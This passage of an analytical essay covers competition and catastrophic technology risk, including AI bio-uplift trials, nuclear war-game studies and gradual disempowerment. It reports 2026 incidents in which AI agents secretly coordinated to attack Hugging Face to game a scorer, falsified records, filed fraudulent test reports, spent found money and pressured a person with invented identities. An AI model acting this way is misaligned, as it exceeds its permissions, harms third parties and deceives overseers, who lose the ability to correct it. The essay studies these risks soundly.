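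Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to have proved it. It is also very hard to refute, because the dangerous capabilities need only arrive "at some point", so no amount of safe progress can count decisively against it. A long run of harmless inventions is some evidence that black balls are rare, but weaker evidence than it seems if newer technologies are more powerful than older ones. The hypothesis is more useful for sorting dangers by the response they need than for predicting them. A treaty between governments might prevent a first strike but would not stop a lone attacker, and for that danger Bostrom considers much more extensive surveillance.

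### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can also spread a dangerous capability. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can act alone, for example by publishing a discovery. Each member wants to act only if it would benefit everyone, but may misjudge whether it would. Whether anyone acts depends on the member with the most favourable estimate, so the larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody takes a harmful step.

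If the step is in fact harmful, and each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 100 actors each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With ten actors it is just under 10 per cent, and with 500 it is more than 99 per cent. The danger therefore grows as a technology gets cheaper and more people can use it, even if nobody becomes more reckless.

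The formula assumes that one actor's mistake does not make another's more or less likely. This is seldom quite true. AI companies read the same research, hire one another's staff and run similar tests. If the 100 actors formed 20 groups of five that always decided alike, the chance that someone acts would fall to 18 per cent. If all 100 always decided alike, it would be 1 per cent. Actors may also influence one another in ways that raise the risk, as when one company releases a model and others see no further point in withholding theirs.

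Two cases from the history of nuclear weapons show how the curse can work. In the late 1970s, according to Bostrom and colleagues, people thought only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. In 1939 Rotblat, who later left Los Alamos, realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project.

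Rotblat's change of mind suggests that competition can increase *p* as well as *N*. He still thought the bomb was just as dangerous as before, but he shared what he knew because he feared that a rival would build it first.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could, for example, first ask whether most of those able to act would agree. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents who ignored such advice have often done good. Ellsberg, the nuclear adviser who recalled the missile gap, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues would presumably have opposed the leak. The proposal is therefore better suited to irreversible steps, such as releasing a model's weights, than to dissent in general.

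The curse can also work in reverse when a plan needs everyone's cooperation. If a pause in AI development would work only with every company taking part, the company that values the pause least can make it fail.

### What happened when people tried

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the usual historical test of whether small groups can cause mass destruction. It had plenty of money, it recruited trained scientists, and its leaders wanted to kill on a large scale, but it largely failed to do so. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The movement had also tried to use biological weapons, but those attempts are not known to have killed anyone.

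Aum's failure is evidence that money, scientists and the will to kill are not enough, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if a similar group had better advice. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that many past attempts to make biological weapons failed largely because the people involved lacked the right expertise. If so, a good enough AI adviser would remove an important obstacle.

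AI models already do well on written tests of this expertise. In 2025, SecureBio and its partners gave virologists difficult questions about what had gone wrong in laboratory experiments. The virologists averaged about 22 per cent in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that by 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55 and 61 per cent.

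Answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying one out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps in producing a virus.

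The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI help did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could have done anything from moderately reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

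So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI help also got further on average, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

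The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which made their work easier. But they could study only during the sessions and had to work alone, whereas an armed group could take years and divide the work among its members.

On computer-based tasks the benefit was much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The two studies measured different things, so the ratios of 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that much of the advantage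 on computer-based tasks does not carry over to laboratory work.

### Whether hands-on skill is a barrier

The usual explanation for that loss is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been available for decades and that the hard part is carrying them out. Biologists learn by apprenticeship, as plumbers and surgeons do. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately depends on a feel for the material, and students may fail dozens of times before they get it right.

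The laboratory trial supports this only partly. In both groups, participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. But keeping cells alive, which the researchers had expected to require a mentor, was fairly easy. About 55 per cent of the internet group and 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded.

Some participants failed because the AI was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models, which found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including recommending the wrong materials and methods. Lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and better models could remove some of the others. The paper reports that the models of 2026 give more accurate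 advice.

This is the most important later result because it weakens the reassuring interpretation of the original trial. A beginner who failed after following bad instructions might have succeeded with good ones. Nobody can tell from the transcripts alone how often this would have happened, since beginners can also fail with perfect instructions. Finding out would require another laboratory trial with current models.

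In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, other SecureBio scientists dispute the tacit knowledge objection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic skills. They conclude that society should not rely on attackers' inexperience for its security. Even if they are right, basic skills may not be enough for an attack that could devastate civilisation. Tacit knowledge probably protects better against the most ambitious attacks than against simpler ones, but nobody has measured how much better.

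### How rare the motive is

A different objection is that hardly anyone wants to commit mass murder. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says "most people don't want to do terrorism". Those who do rarely have the biological expertise and resources to carry out a deadly attack.

Amodei replies in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could break this link by giving intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one person in ten million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could, or 800 people in a world of eight billion. If one person in 100,000 had the necessary ability, and ability were unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both would be 0.008. If AI gave the ability to one person in 100, it would be eight.

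There may be even fewer capable attackers today than such a calculation implies, because people who train for years in a laboratory have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. AI advice would not come with either restraint. The rarity of the motive is therefore a strong protection while the ability is also rare, but much weaker if the ability becomes common. Newer models have made expert advice more widely available, but it is still uncertain whether they have made more people able to carry out an attack.

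### Whether defences spread as fast

Defenders can use new technology too. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes when protection becomes good and cheap enough, so a dangerous invention may not stay dangerous forever. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab in Britain, with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medicine and vaccine development and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Homeland Security Newswire lists a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

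RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends several layers: restricting access to AI models, screening orders for materials, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. If an attacker had to get past four independent barriers that each stopped 70 per cent of attempts, fewer than one attempt in 100 would succeed. But if the attacker used an open-weight model on private hardware, nobody could restrict access or watch for misuse. With only two barriers left, about nine attempts in 100 would succeed, roughly eleven times as many.

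These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why checks on physical materials matter more as models spread. An attacker with a free model still has to obtain supplies, and a supplier can refuse an order whichever model gave the advice. Timing is harder to fix, because although software companies can sometimes repair a flaw within days, testing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes much longer than four months. A dangerous ability could therefore reach the public well before the defence against it.

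## How competition can take decisions out of human hands

The dangers in the last section involve someone choosing to release a model or build a weapon. But rivalry could also lead to a catastrophe that nobody chose, because people had given up the relevant decisions or lost them. This could happen in at least four ways. A company might run an AI system that it can't yet control. Commanders and managers might let AI systems act without human approval because their rivals already do. AI might take over the research that determines how fast AI advances. Or institutions that rely less on people might slowly outcompete those that rely on them more. The first two mainly threaten control over particular AI systems, while the last two also threaten control over technological progress.

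### Haste

When its rivals are close, a company may rush to train or use a more capable system before its monitoring has caught up. If the system then does something the company did not intend, the company finds out late, though it can still repair the damage if the system is weak enough. Waiting for better safeguards would prevent this, but a rival might use that time to get ahead.

The best-documented recent case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, was supposed to have no contact with the others or the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages anyway, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates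 AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to reject such answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores.

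Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and still took part. OpenAI describes one that held back from unauthorised harm until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. But of 533 agents already active when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. A safety test on one agent alone would probably have missed this, because the agents influenced each other.

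OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. The agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, during training, and later that month an internal team saw both the messages and forbidden internet use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July a security team repaired the affected system, which wiped the messages. The people in charge did not know what the messages were for, and the agents soon started again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. By then the agents had also taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

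Some of the missing precautions already existed. OpenAI had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The agents also lacked protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In a later test, adding the standard ChatGPT set-up and instructions made the model less likely to attack infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of a hundred or more.

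The missing safeguards are weak evidence that competition caused the incident. A company in a hurry might be expected to leave them out, but staff could also have left the monitors off because they thought a sealed test did not need them. OpenAI does not mention rivals, and instead blames training that rewarded cheating, tasks that agents could not safely abandon, unauthorised communication, agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals, and gaps in its safeguards. METR could not settle the question, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the origins of the behaviour in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a fuller inquiry that would cover the training and whether the planned fixes would work. To test whether haste was the reason, investigators would also need to know who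 decided to leave the monitors off, and why.

How far OpenAI lost control is also debatable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell counts the incident as a "significant loss of control", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The article also cites a United Nations scientific panel, which defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, but it began stopping the tests on 19 July, after its security alert, and its account mentions no resistance from the agents. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, always with the stated purpose of fooling the scorer rather than people. The agents were out of control mainly because nobody was watching them closely enough. That is less alarming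 than a system nobody can switch off, but a more capable system might do something irreversible in the same eleven days.

### The other incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face attack was one of many. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian report that draws partly on Fortune, describe these among others:

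| When in 2026 | Developer | What the system did | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Google | Broke into three companies during a security test | September |
| 18 June | OpenAI | Entered an Australian government portal for health statistics | September |
| 26 June | OpenAI | Spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found | OpenAI identified it in September |
| 18 July | Anthropic | Sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder | October |
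| Summer | Anthropic | Invented identities to press a person into accepting harmful software | October |

These incidents are related. The same contractor, the security start-up Irregular, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke into other companies, and a spokesperson linked the Meta case to a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Counting each developer separately therefore exaggerates how often models got out of well-built test systems.

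The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. The rise is small, and publicity about Hugging Face could have led people to report more of what was already happening. The count is also a poor measure of severity. In one incident OpenAI disclosed in November, an agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email but never ran them.

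Critics of the industry say such events result from poor security. OpenAI says alignment failed as much as security did in its own case, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Both can be true, since better security would have contained the agents but would not have changed what they were trying to do. Anthropic's case with the invented identities is the most worrying in the table because the company found it "very difficult to shift" its Mythos 5 model from the attack, even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

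Financiarul reports that OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents. Most happened in May or June but were identified or published months later. A company that releases a new model every few months may have trained the next one before it learns what the last one did.

OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule would probably have helped in June, when staff let the test continue. But the rule also means pausing work for some false alerts, which would not delay a rival without the rule.

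### Delegation

Delegation can remove human control even when every system does what its owner wants. This starts when decisions are needed faster than people can make them. Suppose two rival defence systems each need one minute to choose a response, but one must then wait ten minutes for an officer's approval. In an hour, the system that waits can respond about five times, while the other can respond sixty times. The slower side may drop the approval step or keep it as a formality, with the officer accepting whatever the system proposes. Managers face a milder version of this choice if a competitor's software sets prices or places orders without human approval.

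People also delegate when there is too much to check. METR's investigators had no rival, but they had only six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts of what AI had done, and they say they had to hand much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

Whether to use nuclear weapons is the decision people most want humans to make. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of it. These promises do not cover everything that happens before the decision. A president who chooses among three options has less control if a language model wrote the options and the assessment behind them.

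Researchers have used simulated crises to see what language models do in this position. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and simultaneously chose one of about 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but did not have to do it. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

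At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and two of those were accidents imposed on a model that had chosen a slightly less extreme action. The models never used any of their eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

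GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. But a government that tested this model only in crises without a deadline would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

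The games were also built for conflict. The states were fictional, one leader had a taste for risk, and one side won every match. Some scenarios told a player that its opportunity might not come again. No humans played the same games, so we can't tell from Payne's figures whether the models were more warlike than people would have been. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues summarise it as finding that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

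Jensen and colleagues used a simpler design and collected many more answers. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, the most restrained model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 per cent of its answers, and the least restrained did so in 23 per cent. Nearly all of these answers were threats. The model that most often chose to use the weapons did so in 1.9 per cent of its answers, although it was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

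These rates look far lower than Payne's, but a crisis involves many decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in about 48 per cent of games. Real decisions are not independent, and one strike makes another more likely. The calculation still shows why a low rate per answer is not very reassuring in a system that acts repeatedly without human approval.

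The models were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and adding a few sentences about a threat to the state's survival raised the rate for three of them. A commander who asked once could not tell whether the advice reflected the crisis, the wording or chance.

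There is evidence that users can reduce the danger with simple changes. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and ended its use of nuclear weapons. Making its choices less random cut the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

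Their result comes from one model and ten runs of each version. More importantly, they did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. If those countries did just as well, everyone could adopt restraint. If they lost territory, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's slower games, a general who chose software by its record in war games would pick the more aggressive model. These studies show how the models that a government might hand control to behave, but they do not show that rivalry would force it to hand over control, because none of them tests whether a side that waits for human approval loses to one that does not.

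The pressure to delegate is likely to vary with the decision. It is strong in missile defence, where a warning may leave only minutes to respond, and much weaker for a state whose weapons could survive a first strike, since it can wait and check. Outside war, some institutions have so far chosen caution. Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are restricting what their AI agents can access and reviewing how to stop them. India's central bank has proposed that the firms it regulates be able to override or switch off a model. A runaway agent could lose a bank more money than acting quickly would gain. Delegation stops where mistakes would harm the delegator more than delay would, or where rivals can agree to wait and can verify that the others are waiting too.

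### AI that does AI research

Delegating AI research to AI systems is especially risky. A company that automates part of this work may finish its next model sooner and use it to build the one after that, so its rivals have to automate too or fall behind. People at each company can still give orders, but they understand a smaller share of the work and have less time to judge a model before it helps to build its successor. Pausing for a month also means giving up more progress when progress is fast.

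Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, so an outside check might produce different ones. The increase is large in any case, but the company found no sustained doubling of speed.

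These two findings are consistent. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74 per cent of the original time, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The real gain could be smaller, because AI does not work instantly, or larger, if AI also speeds up the parts that people lead.

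Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining. Suppose that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement *k* times as large. The total improvement is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + ... times the original gain, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The feedback doubles the original gain at *k* = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at *k* = 0.9, but it dies out in both cases. Once *k* reaches 1, progress is self-sustaining until something else runs short, such as chips, electricity or time to run experiments.

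If the estimate is right, people at these companies still largely set the pace, and development would slow if they stopped pushing. They could lose this position if *k* rises as AI takes on more of the work, though *k* could also fall if the easy discoveries run out. There is danger even when *k* is below 1. At 0.9, a company could move from one generation of models to the next much faster than anyone can test them.

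Faults may also pass from one generation of AI to the next, because AI increasingly checks the work of other AI. In one of OpenAI's incidents, a model got around a block to download hospital data without permission, and the model grading it did not consistently flag the behaviour. In another, on 6 October, the checking model itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of a test's results. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Financiarul, explains that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards it, which makes cheating more likely next time. OpenAI found the same pattern in its own training, where an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward.

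A shortage of computing power could halt this process without anyone deciding to stop it. Otherwise, companies would have to slow down deliberately, for instance by waiting before using a new model in research, as Anthropic already does for 14 days.

### Gradual displacement

People could also lose control without an accident or sudden acceleration. A business that needs fewer people to make its decisions may grow faster than its competitors, and a government that relies less on its citizens may find it easier to ignore them. Each change looks sensible on its own. Grey and Segerie classify this danger as systemic because it does not require any single AI system to behave badly.

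Bostrom gave an early and extreme version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He asked what would happen if evolution continued without direction among minds that could copy and redesign themselves. Much of what people value, such as humour, play, art and friendship, takes time and resources. Minds that gave these up to work might multiply faster than minds that kept them. Some might go further and replace parts of themselves with mental tools they bought, until no conscious person was left. The result could be a technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare mattered. Bostrom presented this as a possibility, not a forecast, and he thought only a single world authority, which he called a singleton, could reliably prevent it.

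Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applies evolutionary reasoning to the AI industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, traits that pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions, since companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that perform badly. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to favour systems that replace human workers, deceive others and gain power, even if nobody wants this outcome, as in Schmookler's Parable of the Tribes.

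Selection works faster when the advantage is larger. Suppose firms that have removed people from their decisions make up 1 per cent of an economy. If they grow 10 per cent faster each year than the rest, they will take about 48 years to reach half of it. If they grow 50 per cent faster, they will take about 11. A society can change its laws many times in 48 years, so the argument is much more worrying if the advantage is large. We cannot tell from Hendrycks's conditions how large it will be.

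The researcher Andrew Critch tells a story of how this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In it, companies adopt AI tools that do the work of managers. The most automated companies grow fastest and trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that people can neither follow nor stop. The web eventually uses up resources that humans need to live. Critch stresses that if one company refused to take part, another would fill its place, so persuading or repairing any one of them would not change the outcome.

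Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. People have influence through voting and consumer choice, but also because they can withhold their labour. If AI replaces human labour and thought, institutions will lose a reason to keep people satisfied. Losses of influence can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn their money without workers could spend some of it on weakening regulation, and a state that taxes those companies instead of its citizens might have less reason to resist. People could eventually lose so much influence that they could not recover it, as in Joy's worry that society would depend on machines too much to switch them off.

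### Whether people would really lose control

One objection is that machines have owners. If an AI managing a company does what shareholders want, the shareholders are in charge, even if they understand little of the daily work. Rich people have long ruled through servants who knew more than they did. Voters could have AI advisers that read every bill and warn them when a government acted against their interests. In Critch's story, AI that really served people would presumably warn its owners long before the air or water ran out, and help them agree on limits.

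One possible reply, based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is that owners who spend profits on human purposes have less to reinvest than owners who let their businesses grow as fast as they can, so competition may wear down their influence. AI that serves owners also does little for people who own nothing. An AI adviser can tell a voter that the government is ignoring her, but that helps only if the government still needs her vote. This reply is convincing for most people but less so for owners, who might accept slower growth for a long time if the law protected their property. The objection may therefore describe a world in which only a small number of humans stay in control.

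States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many tax their citizens little and also largely ignore them. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. If the comparison holds, political rights are more likely to survive automation in established democracies than in other countries.

Another criticism is that selection will favour obedient AI, because customers will buy systems that follow instructions and abandon those that do not, much as breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to hold back a model that did not reliably stay within its permissions gives this some support. But buyers can select only for behaviour they notice. The scoring program in OpenAI's training rewarded cheating because it checked only the result, and many of the incidents remained hidden for months. Hendrycks answers that the people choosing are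 under pressure themselves, so a firm may keep a system it distrusts because the system wins business. In Critch's story, even perfectly obedient systems could together follow every company's instructions and still bring about a result that no company wanted.

A more fundamental criticism, based on markets, is that people never had this control, so losing it would not be a catastrophe. Nobody controls the world economy or decides how much bread a city needs, yet the bread arrives. Ellul and Winner similarly doubted that anyone ever controlled technology.

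Kulveit and colleagues can accept that nobody controls markets, because their concern is what keeps markets useful to people. A bakery supplies a city because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If nobody needed their work, the market could run just as smoothly while supplying mainly machines and their owners. Pensions, shares or public payments could maintain people's spending power, but human welfare would then depend much more on politics, and on citizens keeping enough influence to defend that income.

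Neither side can point to an economy that has gone through this change. The most useful evidence would be early, undramatic signs of whether people's share of income falls as AI takes over more work, whether governments become less responsive as they rely less on taxing wages, and whether an institution that has automated a decision can still return it to people. A hospital or ministry could test the last of these by running for a week without its AI.

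## Proposals for regaining control and what each requires

Joy's essay gave a warning and proposed a remedy, and other people have since proposed more. Each proposal targets a different step toward catastrophe: no rival can stop alone, rivals trade safety for speed, dangerous capabilities spread, and humans lose control. Several of the proposals depend on someone first solving a problem they don't address.

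### Relinquishment

Joy wanted humanity to stop developing the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". A technology that nobody develops cannot spread or escape control, so relinquishment would interrupt the last two steps. It would not address the first, because a country that gives up a technology still has to worry about countries that have not.

Joy expected that checking compliance would require inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale because companies would be doing much of the research. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations. He thought earlier treaties had done much of the groundwork. This was too hopeful, since the biological weapons treaty had no routine inspections and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

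Kurzweil, whose conversation had first alarmed Joy, accepted most of the warning but disputed how much technology anyone could give up. In *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), he argued that nanotechnology results from miniaturisation in countless projects with different aims, so a government could not close it down like a single programme. He thought that abandoning such a broad field would push the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people.

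He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which scientists stay in a field but give up particular designs. One example was a proposed guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was to build machines that lack their own copying instructions and must request them from a secure central server, which could refuse.

Narrow relinquishment requires giving up much less, because a company that stops making self-copying machines can still sell other kinds. But it works only if people can separate the dangerous part of a technology from the rest. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that technology's benefits and risks are deeply entangled, which is hard to reconcile with his own proposal for narrow relinquishment. Separating them is especially hard in AI, where a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

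The philosopher Max More objected even more strongly in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought worldwide relinquishment had practically no chance of happening, and he called one-sided relinquishment "unilateral disarmament" because it would leave the technology to the people least fit to have it. He also thought it wrong to hold back research that might cure the sick and slow ageing. He would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he thought survival alone was not enough.

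More's objection holds for a ban that nobody can check, because such a ban recreates the prisoner's dilemma. His alternative, developing the technologies faster in open societies, assumes that responsible owners make them safe. That may be true of a weapon, but not of a system that its owners cannot control. His moral argument is strong against a permanent ban on a whole field but much weaker against a temporary, narrow one, which would delay some cures without giving them up.

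### Developing protection first

Kurzweil and More both wanted defences to advance quickly. Bostrom generalised this into the principle of differential technological development, which means slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. It mainly addresses the spread of dangerous capability. It may also ease the trade-off between safety and speed if the protective work includes AI safety research.

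One proposal is to speed up work on defensive technologies so that they arrive before the threats they protect against. Suppose a new means of attack is ten years away and the defence against it twelve, leaving two years of exposure. If researchers worked on the defence 25 per cent faster, it would arrive after 9.6 years, just before the means of attack. Unlike relinquishment, this doesn't require everyone to take part. One country can pay for vaccines or better computer security without weakening itself, whatever its rivals do.

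But somebody has to tell the two kinds of technology apart in time. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who doubted that anyone could. He pointed out that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society on balance, yet Joy wanted such judgements before a technology existed.

The principle requires less than Dertouzos asked for. A health ministry can decide to stockpile vaccines without judging whether biotechnology as a whole is good. It only has to know that vaccines protect people and are hard to use against them. His objection is stronger for AI, because much AI research is both protective and dangerous. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer but also more useful, so companies may deploy it sooner and more widely. In the race model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, safety research could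 make a race more dangerous.

Defences may also come too late. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that defenders might eventually secure every critical computer system, but expect a period before then when AI can attack systems that are not yet fully protected. Slowing the dangerous technology would shorten that period, but this again requires getting rivals to slow down.

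### What a verified agreement needs

A verified agreement acts directly on the first step. In the basic two-player game, each side gets 3 if both pause, and a side that races while the other pauses gets 4. Suppose both promise to pause, and inspectors catch a side that races in secret with probability *q* and impose a penalty *P*. Secret racing is then worth 4 − *qP* on average, so keeping the promise is better when

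4 − *qP* < 3, which simplifies to *qP* > 1.

If *P* is 4, a cheat who gets caught ends up with nothing, and inspectors need to catch more than 25 per cent of cheats. If *P* is 2, they need to catch more than half. If *P* is below 1, even certain detection will not deter anyone.

Inspectors can also wrongly accuse an honest side. If this happens with probability *f*, keeping the promise is worth only 3 − *fP*, and the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*P* > 1. With a penalty of 4 and a 5 per cent chance of a false accusation, inspectors would have to catch more than 30 per cent of cheats.

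These targets are modest because a cheat gains only 1 in the example. If a government gained 10 more from secretly racing than from pausing, a penalty of 4 would never be enough to deter it. The other side also has to impose the penalty before the cheat wins, since it may be unable to afterwards. Governments that think superintelligence would bring permanent dominance are therefore the hardest to hold to a treaty, unless they also think it would probably destroy them.

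### How ready the methods are

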